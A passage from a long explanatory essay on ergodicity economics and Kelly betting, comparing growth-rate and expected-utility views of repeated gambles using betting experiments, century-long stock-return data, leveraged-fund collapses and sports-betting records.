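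The experiments also leave open how people treat their own money. Suppose someone has 1,000 kroner in the game and 100,000 in savings, and can take the gamble that multiplies the game balance by 0.447 or 2.239. The gamble is worth about 339 kroner to them if they want their total wealth to grow as fast as possible, but nothing if they consider only the game balance. Collins pointed out that participants behaved as if the game balance were all they had, and the growth theory does not explain why. In the 2021 journal version, Meder and colleagues describe the behaviour as close to maximising the growth of "in-game wealth", but the 2019 abstract did not include that qualification.

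The experimenters tried to make the money feel real by telling participants about it days ahead and crediting it about 90 minutes before the choices began. But a participant who lost all of it still kept the fee for taking part.

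## Records of investors, gamblers and funds

Unlike participants in the betting experiments, who played with the experimenters' money, shareholders risk their own. Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, calculated the return on each of 29,754 common stocks between January 1926 and December 2025. The calculation assumes that a buyer holds each stock for as long as it appears in the database, reinvests the dividends and makes no other trades.

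The mean return is 30,621%, enough to turn a dollar into $307, but the median is −6.9%, which would have left 93 cents. Only 48.2% of the stocks made any gain. According to Morningstar's *Unconventional wisdom*, 41.2% beat Treasury bills, short-term US government debt that investors treat as nearly risk-free.

One company provides almost half of the mean. A dollar invested in Altria, a tobacco firm, grew to $4.4 million over the century, which adds $149 to the mean. Altria's return was a fairly modest 16.5% a year, and the median among the 30 best stocks was 13%. Those 30 traded for 94 years on average, whereas half of all stocks traded for less than seven. So part of the gap between mean and median comes from unequal lifetimes, a difference that doesn't arise among players who have all tossed a coin the same number of times. Over single decades the gap is smaller but still large. In *Do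 Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, Bessembinder (2018) found a mean ten-year return of 107% and a median of 16% for 1926 to 2016.

Shareholders gained $91 trillion more over the century than Treasury bills would have paid them. Of the 29,081 firms, 1,082 (3.7%) account for all of that net gain, and 46 account for half. Another 10,802 firms also created wealth, but their gains only offset the $10.7 trillion that the remaining 17,197 lost. Dollar totals give more weight to large companies, so they reflect size as well as compounding. The pattern also appears outside the US. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* summarises a study of 64,000 stocks worldwide from 1991 to 2020, in which 57.4% of non-US stocks did worse than US Treasury bills.

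### How compounding skews returns

Bessembinder gives the example of a share that is equally likely to rise or fall by 20% in each period. After two periods, the return is 44% a quarter of the time, −4% half the time and −36% a quarter of the time. The mean return is zero, but the chance of a loss is 75%.

For a more realistic share, typical growth is lower than mean growth by half the variance, as in geometric Brownian motion. A share expected to beat Treasury bills by 0.8% a month will therefore fall behind them in most months if its monthly standard deviation is above 12.6%. Across all stocks and months from 1926 to 2016, the standard deviation of monthly returns was 18.1%.

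Many stocks have behaved much like the double-or-halve bet. Over their lifetimes, 71.7% of stocks had a positive average monthly return, but only 49.5% made money for someone who held them throughout. Nearly 5,800 stocks therefore made no profit for such a holder despite a positive average monthly return.

Bessembinder simulated stock returns by compounding independent monthly returns with volatility similar to that of real stocks. The simulated ten-year returns were more than twice as skewed as the real ones, which suggests that a stock's returns in different months are not independent.

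Bessembinder also simulated an investor who, much like an all-in player, put everything into one randomly chosen stock each month from 1926 to 2016. Before trading costs, this investor did worse than Treasury bills in 73% of the simulations and worse than the market in 96%. The market's monthly volatility was only 5.4%, because gains in some stocks offset losses in others, as they do in a pool of players.

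### Delisting as an exit

Between 1926 and 2016, the most common lifetime return on a stock, rounded to the nearest 5%, was a loss of 100%, which occurred in 3,071 stocks, or 11.8% of the total. A shareholder in such a company has little left to compound, and the stock usually stops trading on the exchange. Delisting after such a loss resembles an absorbing state, but stocks also leave the exchange for very different reasons.

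| Status at the end of 2016 | Stocks | Median lifetime return | Share with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still trading | 4,138 | 65% | 64% |
| Merged, exchanged or liquidated | 12,560 | 103% | 74% |
| Removed by the exchange | 9,187 | −92% | 10% |

More stocks disappeared through mergers and similar events than through removal, and most stocks in the first group made money. A shareholder whose company is taken over receives cash or other shares and can invest again, unlike a player who has lost everything.

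Even stocks removed from an exchange seldom become completely worthless. The database has only 375 cases in which the final return was a loss of exactly 100%, because most removed shares could still be sold elsewhere for a small price. At least 1,071 stocks were removed because their price had fallen below the exchange's minimum, much as a gambler with some money left may be unable to meet a table's minimum stake.

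### Funds that reset their leverage every day

A leveraged fund can lose all its value in one day. It aims for a fixed multiple of a share's daily return and resets its position each day to keep that multiple. The GraniteShares 2x Long LCID Daily ETF, for example, aimed for twice the daily return of shares in Lucid, an electric-car maker.

On 14 July 2026, Lucid's shares fell by 50%. According to Benzinga (2026), the fund had its exposure to Lucid through swap contracts, and the firm on the other side then used its right to end them. GraniteShares, the fund's issuer, announced in *Fund Delisting* (2026) that closing the position had pushed the value of the fund's assets below zero, and that it would remove the fund from the Nasdaq exchange.

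A fund that returns twice a share's daily change loses everything if the share halves in a day. One that returns three times the opposite of the daily change loses everything if the share rises by a third. In October 2025, shares in the chipmaker AMD rose by as much as 38% in a day, which wiped out a product of this second kind that held about $3 million, according to Bloomberg's *AMD Product's Total Wipeout Offers Warning as Firms Seek 3x ETFs* (2025). The issuer's notice, GraniteShares' *GRSH* (2025), put the product's value at zero. A similar fund that bet against Nvidia lost 92% in one day in November 2026, according to Ehsan's *This 3x Short Nvidia Fund Collapsed By 92% in One Day* (2026). Holders of the Nvidia fund could in principle recover if it grew 12.5-fold, but holders of the AMD product could not.

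Daily leverage also does damage without any such jump, much as too large a stake does. If a share has a mean daily return of m and a standard deviation of s, a fund with multiple L has a mean return of Lm but a typical growth rate of only about

Lm − L²s²/2.

The amount subtracted is just as large for a fund that bets against the share, since squaring L removes its sign.

The table applies this to a share that is equally likely to rise by 4% or fall by 3.85% each day. One rise and one fall cancel out, as in the double-or-halve bet, but the moves are smaller. The figures cover a year of 252 trading days and exclude fees and borrowing costs.

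| Investment | Mean return | Median return | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share itself | 21% | 0% | 47% |
| Fund with twice the daily return | 47% | −32% | 62% |
| Fund with three times the daily return | 79% | −69% | 71% |
| Fund with three times the opposite return | −44% | −90% | 88% |

Tripling the daily return raises the mean return from 21% to 79% but turns the median return from about zero into a loss of more than two thirds. GraniteShares warns investors that its funds will lose money over longer periods if the share price is flat. The document for a fund that triples Nvidia's daily return recommends holding the fund for one day, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek AI Crash*.

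ETF Database's *GraniteShares 2x Long LCID Daily ETF* shows that the Lucid fund had already lost about 97% over a year before its last day. If Lucid's share price had ended the year unchanged, it would have had to move nearly 12% a day for compounding to cause such a loss, so a falling share price must account for much of it.

### Sports bettors who stake more after winning

Real bettors tend to stake more after a win than after a loss, but the difference is smaller than for the reactive gambler, who doubles the stake after a win and halves it after a loss. Xu and Harvey studied 565,915 bets that 776 customers of an online betting exchange placed in 2010. Xu reports in *A Study on Cognitive Biases in Gambling* that the median stake for bets in pounds was £14. It was £18.47 after one win and £20.45 after two, compared with £10.89 after one loss and £10 after two. The median after one win was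 therefore 1.7 times the median after one loss, whereas the reactive gambler's ratio is four. The pattern was weaker among customers who bet in euros or dollars.

Staking more after a win is not necessarily a mistake, because a Kelly player does the same. Xu suggests that winners may have had more money to bet. The records list stakes, odds and payouts but not account balances, so the share of their money that the bettors risked is unknown.

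Bettors on winning streaks also chose safer bets. After six straight wins, the median bet offered a profit of 15p for each pound staked, compared with £1.11 across all bets and £6 after six straight losses. This explains why bettors won 76% of the time after six wins and 23% after six losses. Larger stakes at such short odds do not necessarily carry more risk.

Demaree, Weaver and Juergensen objected that people who always choose safe bets will have longer winning streaks. Xu and Harvey replied that bettors with longer streaks did not choose significantly safer bets over the whole year. But they compared only a few groups, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The test also looked at odds, not stakes, which could have a similar problem if people who bet large sums on favourites place many of the bets that follow wins.

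Romero Cortés, Gainsbury and colleagues found a similar rise in stakes from one day to the next among Australian bettors. Bettors staked 41.1% more after a winning day, according to *House-Money Effect In Sports Gambling Raises Risks, Study Finds*. After a losing day, they moved to longer odds without raising their stakes, InGame reports.

Most gambling, unlike the double-or-halve bet, has a negative expected return. Bookmakers set odds so that they take in more than they pay out, as Stanford IFDM's *The rise of sports betting* explains. On an exchange, customers' gains and losses cancel out before the operator takes its commission. Front Office Sports' *Online Sports Gambling Leads to Huge Jump in Bankruptcies, Researchers Find* covers research linking legal online betting to more bankruptcies in the US. Those bankruptcies do not illustrate ruin from favourable bets. In a losing game the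 mean falls too, so expected value alone is a reason not to play.

### What records cannot settle

Nobody knows the true odds of a stock. The overall monthly volatility of 18.1% equals about 63% a year. If a stock with that volatility trades for 6.8 years, the median in the latest data, an estimate of its expected yearly return has a standard error of about 24 percentage points. So a stock that lost nearly all its value may have been a favourable bet with bad luck, or a bad business from the start. Similarly, the nearly 5,800 stocks with positive average monthly returns but no lifetime gain did not necessarily have positive expected returns.

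Real gamblers also stop playing or add money, which the player in the model never does. *Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) found that gamblers were more likely to stop after a loss than after a win. Someone who stops with £5 left appears to have survived, even if a few more bets would have taken the rest. Someone who goes broke can deposit another £50 and keep betting, though the model treats ruin as permanent. *Gambling Away Stability* finds that households put less into brokerage accounts when they bet more on sports, so money from elsewhere can keep a betting account going.

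A fund's record does not show its investors' results either. One person may have held the Lucid fund for a day and made a profit, while another held it until it collapsed. According to Pensions & Investments' *LCDL* (2026), investors withdrew about $1 million in the month before the collapse, leaving $4.05 million in the fund the day before.

Failed investments often disappear from the data. Bessembinder avoids this problem by including the final returns of stocks that left the exchange. Counting only the stocks still trading at the end of 2016 would have changed the median lifetime return from a 2.3% loss to a 65% gain. But a missing fund did not necessarily lose everything. *Leverage Shares Is Shutting Down 13 Single-Stock Leveraged ETFs* (Mauck, 2026) reported that the issuer Leverage Shares was closing 13 leveraged funds in October 2026 because they had attracted too little money. A later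 list of funds on sale would omit them along with the Lucid fund.

The scarcity of old stock-market fortunes is just as hard to interpret. In the foreword to *Stocks for the Long Run Revisited*, Laurence Siegel notes that a dollar invested in US shares in 1871 would have grown to more than $20,000 by 2025, after inflation. Yet hardly any families are known to have become vastly rich by leaving such an investment alone. Investors may have picked the wrong shares, but their families may also have paid taxes, divided the money among heirs or spent it. Like an insurer's fixed payments, regular spending drains a volatile fortune, so a family can run out of money even if its investments do well on average.

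## What the results say about expected value as a guide to choice

Physicists and economists on both sides of the debate agree that the double-or-halve bet increases mean wealth by 25% a round, that the typical player gains nothing if wealth is divisible, and that whole coins or a flat fee ruin everyone who never stops. They disagree about whether one person with one fortune should take the bet, and neither the mathematics nor records of past bets can settle that question.

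Someone who goes by expected value alone accepts the bet every time. Most economists would first ask how much the money is worth to that person. They describe this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each level of wealth, and recommend the option with the highest average utility. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, trace this approach to Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer in the 1720s.

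### Four attitudes to the same bet

Suppose a player has 100 divisible coins and nothing else, and can stake them all on one fair toss. The table shows the player's decision under each of four utility functions. The third column gives the guaranteed sum the player would value as much as the bet.

| Utility of W coins | Average utility after the toss | Equivalent sure sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
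| W | 25% higher | 125 coins | accept |
| √W | 6.1% higher | 112.5 coins | accept |
| ln W | unchanged | 100 coins | indifferent |
| −1/W | lower, from −0.01 to −0.0125 | 80 coins | refuse |

The square-root player is averse to risk and would rather have 115 coins for certain than an even chance of 200 or 50. This player still accepts the bet, because the expected return of 25% outweighs the aversion. Any player whose utility is a positive power of wealth will also accept, so the logarithm is the boundary between accepting and refusing. None of the four players' decisions depends on their wealth or on the number of rounds agreed in advance.

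If players can choose their stake, the linear player stakes as much as possible, the logarithmic player stakes the Kelly fraction of one half, and the −1/W player stakes about 24%. The square-root player stakes 100%, which makes typical growth exactly zero. On Peters's coin, which adds 50% to the stake or takes 40% of it, the same player would stake half, twice the Kelly fraction, and typical growth would again be zero.

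Playing in whole coins makes the square-root player more careful when few coins are left. With one coin, the bet leads to two coins or none, for an average utility of 0.71 against 1 for keeping the coin, so the player declines a single toss. With three coins, the player also declines, because the bet's average utility is 1.725 against 1.732 for keeping them. Someone who starts with 100 coins and judges each toss by itself will stop at three. The digit count is certain to fall that far, so this player is certain to lose 97% of the money.

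Planning ahead makes the outcome worse. A square-root player with one coin should bet it if at least ten tosses remain, because the chance of building a new fortune is then worth more than the coin. Otherwise the player should keep it. In a game of 10,000 rounds, about 94% of players who follow this plan go broke.

Risk aversion alone therefore may not prevent ruin. The logarithmic and −1/W players never risk their last coin because their utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no prize can make up for any chance of having nothing. The square-root player is also risk-averse, but has a finite utility at zero, so a large enough prize can make up for some chance of ruin.

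### Peters's case for the growth rate

Peters and several co-authors have argued that the growth rate should guide choice. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that using an average over possible outcomes to make a decision needs a justification, because one person lives through time and cannot share money with copies in parallel worlds. They accept such an average if the person belongs to a large group that shares its resources, like the pools described earlier, or if the quantity's average over players matches its average over time, as is true here of the change in the logarithm of wealth. They propose defining a rational person as one who maximises the time-average growth of wealth. The logarithm then comes from the way wealth multiplies rather than from anyone's feelings about money.

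Peters and Adamou consider one course of action better than another if its probability of being ahead approaches 100% over time. In the whole-coin bet, keeping 100 coins is better than playing, because the share of players who are broke approaches 100%. In the divisible bet, neither course is better, because the chance of being ahead stays close to one half. Rounding down is therefore enough to make refusing the better choice, even though a single toss never has a negative expected return.

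They also connect the rule to expected utility. Suppose some function of wealth changes by random amounts whose distribution is the same at every level of wealth. Maximising the expected change in that function then gives the fastest long-run growth. The function is wealth itself when gains and losses add, and the logarithm of wealth when they multiply. This gave the predictions tested in the experiments described earlier. Cramer's square root fits an intermediate case, where the size of the fluctuations grows with the square root of wealth.

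Peters and Adamou object that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Such people, they write, are certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function happens to fit the pattern of gains and losses. That is true of a linear player who stakes everything on Peters's coin, but it is too strong in general. The −1/W player who stakes 24% on each double-or-halve toss has typical growth of about 4.5% a round, so their utility rises towards its upper limit with probability 1. This player gets rich more slowly than a Kelly player but takes less risk.

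The link to expected utility also fails for flat fees, one of the two causes of ruin. Peters and Adamou derive a condition that a smoothly varying fortune must meet for a suitable utility function to exist. If fluctuations are proportional to wealth, the average change must be too. A flat fee violates this condition because it takes the same sum from rich and poor players. The comparison rule still works, and still favours keeping the money, but no utility function is equivalent to it.

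Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, extends the growth rule to games between several players. Each player starts with some capital, receives payoffs in capital and tries to maximise its time-average growth. In a growth equilibrium, no player can make their capital grow faster by changing strategy alone. Abramowitz proves that these equilibria are the same as the Nash equilibria (outcomes where no player can gain by changing strategy alone) of an ordinary game whose payoffs are a suitable function of capital.

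For example, suppose a safe move leaves a player with 110 coins, while a risky move leaves 200 or 50 with equal chances, depending on the opponent's unpredictable reply. A player who treats coins as utility takes the risk because it averages 125 coins. If capital multiplies from game to game, the risky move is worth only 100 coins under the growth rule, so the player chooses the safe move. Dynamics can also differ between players. The wealth of a gambler who always bets a fixed fraction of it changes multiplicatively, while the casino's wealth follows another pattern.

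The theorem assumes that all players know one another's payoffs and dynamics. When capital multiplies, it also requires every endowment and payoff to be above zero, so it does not cover a player who could lose everything. Abramowitz calls the answer indeterminate for a single toss when nothing is specified about what follows.

### Replies from economists

Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility can be a sensible guide even if nobody ever receives it. A person compares lists of possible outcomes and their probabilities, knowing that only one outcome will happen. The best-known justifications of the theory, by Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage, do not rely on averages over people or over time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some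 utility function. The theorem does not specify the function, and a player who always maximises expected log wealth meets the conditions.

Doctor and colleagues also give a case in which the growth rate is a poor guide. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. In the first, wealth is divided by 1,000 every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. In the second, wealth grows tenfold in each round with probability 0.9999, and is otherwise divided by 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. The second has the lower growth rate because its rare loss is so extreme. Yet almost everybody would choose it, because it has a better than 99.9% chance of leaving $10 million.

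The growth rate does eventually predict which process is ahead, and a defender could object that three rounds are not the long run. But the first process becomes more likely to leave the larger sum only after about 6,900 rounds, when that sum has more than 20,000 zeros after the decimal point and is too small to matter to anyone.

Doctor and colleagues add that people spend money throughout their lives and want a steady income, with extra money while raising children. A single growth rate for wealth leaves this out.

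In *The Peters Paradox*, Farmer treats the gap between the rising mean and the falling typical fortune as a case of Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. A person with logarithmic utility already refuses to reinvest everything in Peters's coin, so the example gives economists no reason to abandon expected utility. Farmer still thinks Peters is right to draw attention to ergodicity and uses non-ergodic models in his own research.

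Rao, in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, asks why anyone should assume that people maximise growth. That assumption may suit professional gamblers but not friends playing poker. Rao also doubts that the theory avoids psychology, since it assumes that people judge probabilities correctly and care about growth rates. The growth rule may not distinguish a single toss from a package of two. In the fair double-or-halve bet, for example, one toss, a package of two and no bet all have a typical growth rate of zero, but a linear player with 100 coins values them at 125, 156.25 and 100 coins.

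The harshest reply is *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (2023). It compares the two theories on the standard problem of dividing savings between a risky fund and a safe one. The textbook solution divides the risky fund's expected extra return by the product of its variance and the investor's risk aversion to get the share to put in that fund. If the extra return is 5% and volatility is 20%, an investor with a risk aversion of 2 puts 62.5% in the risky fund. Maximising growth fixes risk aversion at 1 for everyone, so every investor should borrow to put 125% of their savings in the risky fund. The paper also claims that the theory has no falsifiable implications. That claim is hard to defend now that laboratory experiments have tested the theory's prediction about changing attitudes.

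### How Peters and his co-authors answer

Peters and Adamou say the complaint about flexibility applies to expected utility, because an economist can choose a utility function after seeing what people did. They cite a review of about 70 years of research which concluded that functions fitted in one setting predict poorly in another. The growth theory fixes the function in advance from the pattern of gains and losses. This is an advantage for predicting behaviour, but it gives a person who dislikes large swings no reason to accept them.

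Peters and Gell-Mann also reject the idea of a bet isolated from later ones. Someone who loses a house on one bet cannot stake it on the next, so every gamble affects later choices. They say a bet would be a true one-off only if the player died immediately afterwards, and that their method has little to offer in that case. This is a good objection to evaluating each bet separately. But expected utility theory can take later choices into account by working backwards from the last one, as in the exact solution of the 300-flip game in the section on experiments.

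In a later exchange, Ford and Kay argued that the growth theory applies only once time has removed all measurable uncertainty. *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) answers that uncertainty is large where the model operates. The double-or-halve bet supports this answer, since after 100 rounds at the Kelly stake, about 73% of players have between 11 and 11,600 times their starting money. But a person who cares about the width of that range still has a reason to choose a different stake.

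### Samuelson on long horizons

The economist Paul Samuelson opposed the growth rule long before Peters revived it. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he conceded that over enough rounds, someone who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth is almost certain to end up richer than someone who follows their own taste for risk. But he did not think this obliged anyone to change their taste.

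The table uses four utility functions to show why. For each function, it lists the guaranteed multiple of starting wealth that a player would consider as good as playing 100 rounds at each of three stakes.

| Utility of W coins | Staking 100% | Staking 50% (Kelly) | Staking 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4.9 billion | 130,000 | 360 |
| √W | 130,000 | 7,200 | 170 |
| ln W | 1 | 360 | 81 |
| −1/W | 0.0000000002 | 1 | 18 |

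The Kelly stake is best only for the logarithmic player. To the −1/W player, 100 rounds of Kelly betting are worth exactly as much as not betting, because the average of 1/W stays constant at that stake. Playing longer does not lead the four players to agree on a stake. Over 200 rounds, every multiple in the table is squared, so the square-root player's preference for staking everything grows stronger.

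According to *The backward art of investing money*, the advice to maximise long-run growth applies only to people with logarithmic utility. Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly investing in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*. He accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory but argues that they do not detract from its practical uses. He also warns that Kelly investing calls for extremely large stakes when a favourable opportunity is short-lived.

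Samuelson's earlier paper *Risk and Uncertainty* concerns bets of a fixed size. He offered colleagues an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. One refused a single bet but said he would take a hundred. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss. Samuelson replied that his colleague had misapplied the law of large numbers, since repetition makes a loss less likely but raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000.

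He proved that a person who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could reach should refuse the whole series. This condition is demanding because the series could leave the person anywhere from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. A person with logarithmic utility, for example, would refuse one such bet only if they had less than $200. Most people who turn down the single bet would probably accept it if they were rich enough, so the theorem does not show that they should refuse the series.

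### What Kelly betting depends on

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility*, tests several other defences of Kelly betting. Its main example is the double-or-halve bet. A player starts with $100 and stakes half of their money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads returns three times the stake, so each toss doubles or halves the player's money. The Kelly stake in that game is a quarter of the player's money.

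According to the post, the stake that maximises expected money in one round also maximises it over a hundred, because the mean growth factors for each round multiply. The post therefore rejects the defence that expected value suits a single bet but not a series. Someone who dislikes the result for a series should also question maximising expected money in a single bet.

Another defence relies on typical outcomes. Kelly's calculation treats a hundred tosses as 50 heads and 50 tails, which leaves the player of this bet with the original $100. But 51 heads leave $400 and 49 leave $25, an average of $212.50, and both results are almost as likely as 50 heads. Over more tosses, the share of heads tends to get closer to half, but these differences in money keep growing.

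Kelly betting also maximises the median over a long series, but the post gives reasons to doubt that the median is a good general guide. Judging by the median alone ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Using the 2nd percentile instead does not solve the problem, because if a disaster has an unavoidable 10% chance, all options look equally bad by that standard.

Peters's time average is a more serious candidate, but according to the post it is ad hoc, because someone must choose which function of wealth to average and how to turn a real decision into an endlessly repeated game.

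A long series of bets does not push every cautious person towards logarithmic behaviour. The economist Jan Mossin showed that people whose utility is a power of wealth should choose the same stake however many rounds remain. The square-root and −1/W players are examples, so neither drifts towards Kelly. A future bet can still change how much money is worth now. Suppose a traveller needs $5 for a bus and has no other use for money. Without a bet, $2.50 is worthless to the traveller. With a double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin available, it is worth half as much as the full fare.

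The post accepts one argument that does not need logarithmic utility, which is that no rival can beat a Kelly player more than half the time. This is true of a rival who always stakes the same fraction of wealth on the double-or-halve bet, but not of one who can change the fraction after each toss. Over two tosses, such a rival can stake 51% on the first, slightly more than the Kelly player's 50%. If it lands heads, the rival is ahead and stakes 50% on the second toss, as the Kelly player does. If it lands tails, the rival stakes 53% on the second toss and takes the lead if that lands heads. The rival finishes ahead three times out of four, usually by very little, and is further behind in the remaining case.

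Coming out ahead more often can even give circular advice. Imagine three bets, each with three equally likely payouts.

- The first pays 2, 4 or 9 coins.
- The second pays 1, 6 or 8 coins.
- The third pays 3, 5 or 7 coins.

The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. Peters and Adamou avoid such cycles by requiring the chance of being ahead to approach certainty.

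The post rejects most of these arguments but still recommends Kelly betting as a rule of thumb, because it seems a sane way to handle the risk of ruin and other evidence suggests that money has roughly logarithmic value to people. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how people value money, not on the mathematics of repetition.

### Whether accepting near-certain ruin is a mistake

Staking everything on every toss gives a player the highest expected number of coins after 10,000 rounds of the whole-coin bet, although 94.4% of players who do this are broke by the end. The plan still has the highest average before each later toss, with one tie, when a player reaches the last round with a single coin. A player who wants the highest average and goes broke therefore had no better choice at any toss, given what was known at the time. Most people would reject that aim, but someone who holds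 it makes no error in following the plan.

Endless play is different because it has no last round at which to count the money. Each extra round raises the expected value, so no stopping point is best. A player who responds by never stopping ends up with nothing, which is worse than any plan to stop. A Kelly player who never stops also never spends the winnings, but will usually have a fortune if something interrupts the game.

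The game may also end at an unknown time. Suppose wealth is divisible and each round has a chance q of being the last. For someone who stakes everything, expected final wealth is

1.25q / (1 − 1.25(1 − q))

times the start. With a 25% chance of ending each round, that is five times the start. At 20% or below, it is infinite. At 10%, expected wealth is infinite both for a player who stakes everything and for one who stakes half, so a comparison of expected values cannot choose between them. Expected value is a usable guide here only if the game is likely to end soon enough.

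### When every coin does the same good

Valuing money in proportion to its amount makes more sense when the money is spent on helping others. The thousandth coin a person spends on their own comfort helps them less than the first, but the thousandth dose of medicine may save a life just as the first did. Economists call a person risk neutral if they value a 50% chance of two coins as much as one coin for certain.

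Suppose all 1,024 residents of a village have a fatal parasite. One gold coin buys a cure for one resident, chosen at random, and the village has one coin. The pharmacist offers a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, as many times as the villagers like. If they always stake everything and stop at 1,024 coins, they need ten wins in a row, which happens about 1 time in 840. Each resident's chance of survival is therefore about 1 in 840 with the bet and 1 in 1,024 without it.

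Every villager has a reason to vote for the bet, and the expected number of survivors rises from 1 to 1.22. But in 839 cases out of 840, nobody survives. Someone who objects to the bet for that reason has to explain why every villager should accept a lower chance of survival to guarantee that one person lives.

The choice changes if the villagers can bet less than everything. By the classical formula for gambler's ruin, staking one coin at a time gives them a 3.9% chance of reaching 1,024, which raises the expected number of survivors to 40. If the coin were divisible and time unlimited, staking the Kelly fraction, 2% of the money, on each toss would eventually save everyone with probability 1. A risk-neutral planner should prefer both plans to staking everything. As with the capped game in the section on experiments, coins beyond the target are useless, so the best plan is the one most likely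 to reach it. But a successful run of one-coin bets takes about 49,000 tosses on average, so staking everything makes sense if the villagers have time for only ten.

Few causes can use every extra dollar equally well. The second $100 million given to a small field of research probably achieves less than the first, which is a reason for its largest donors to avoid big risks. Small donors can take more risk with their gifts. If someone provides a thousandth of a cause's money, betting the entire gift on a 51% coin risks only 0.1% of the total, far below the Kelly fraction of 2%. But if thousands of donors back the same bet, they all win or lose together, so much more of the cause's money is at risk. Pooling fails for the same reason when one toss decides the outcome for everyone.

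The case against risk neutrality is strongest when the stake is humanity. If pressing a button had a 51% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 49% chance of destroying the world, ten presses would leave a 1 in 840 chance that anyone survived. Even with a 90% chance of success, if 500 separate worlds each kept pressing, the expected number of surviving worlds would fall below one at the 59th press. After 200 presses at those odds, a world's expected happiness would be about 10^51 times the original, although its chance of survival would be less than one in a billion.

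Expected value can account for the part of the objection that says extinction destroys every future generation as well as the people now alive. If winning doubles only present happiness while losing also ends the future, a risk-neutral person should refuse whenever the future is worth more than about 4% of the present. If winning also doubles the value of the future, a larger future raises both the gain and the loss, and the expected value still favours pressing. Someone who refuses that version has to reject risk neutrality, deny that two worlds are twice as good as one, or deny that one person may take such a risk for everybody else.

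A very long future does not make the loss infinite either. If humanity faces a constant 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, its expected future is about 1,000 years. At a constant level of happiness per year, losing that future would be a large but finite loss, which ordinary expected value calculations can still include.

### What counts as ruin and as repetition

One proposed compromise, using expected value for single bets and the growth rate for repeated multiplicative ones, can give contradictory advice about the same gamble, because any fixed series of bets is also a single bet. Two tosses of Peters's coin give a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. The player would accept these odds as a single bet, because the expected return is 10.25%, but refuse them as two rounds of a repeated game, because the growth rate is negative.

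The definition of ruin is just as flexible, because it depends on which money and what period are counted. A gambler who brings only cash to a casino can lose all of it by nine o'clock and still have plenty of money in the bank, so zero is absorbing only for that evening. A rule that puts avoiding ruin above every other aim would, if followed strictly, require spending everything on preventing disasters, because some disaster, such as an asteroid strike, is always possible.

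Whether a player with logarithmic utility accepts the double-or-halve bet depends on what counts as the player's whole wealth. If the player has only 100 coins and stakes them all, the player is indifferent. With one more coin in savings, the possible totals are 201 and 51, compared with a guaranteed 101 for declining. The player accepts because 201 × 51 is 10,251, which is more than 101 × 101, or 10,201. If the game money is divisible and the savings stay untouched, the player would accept any number of rounds.
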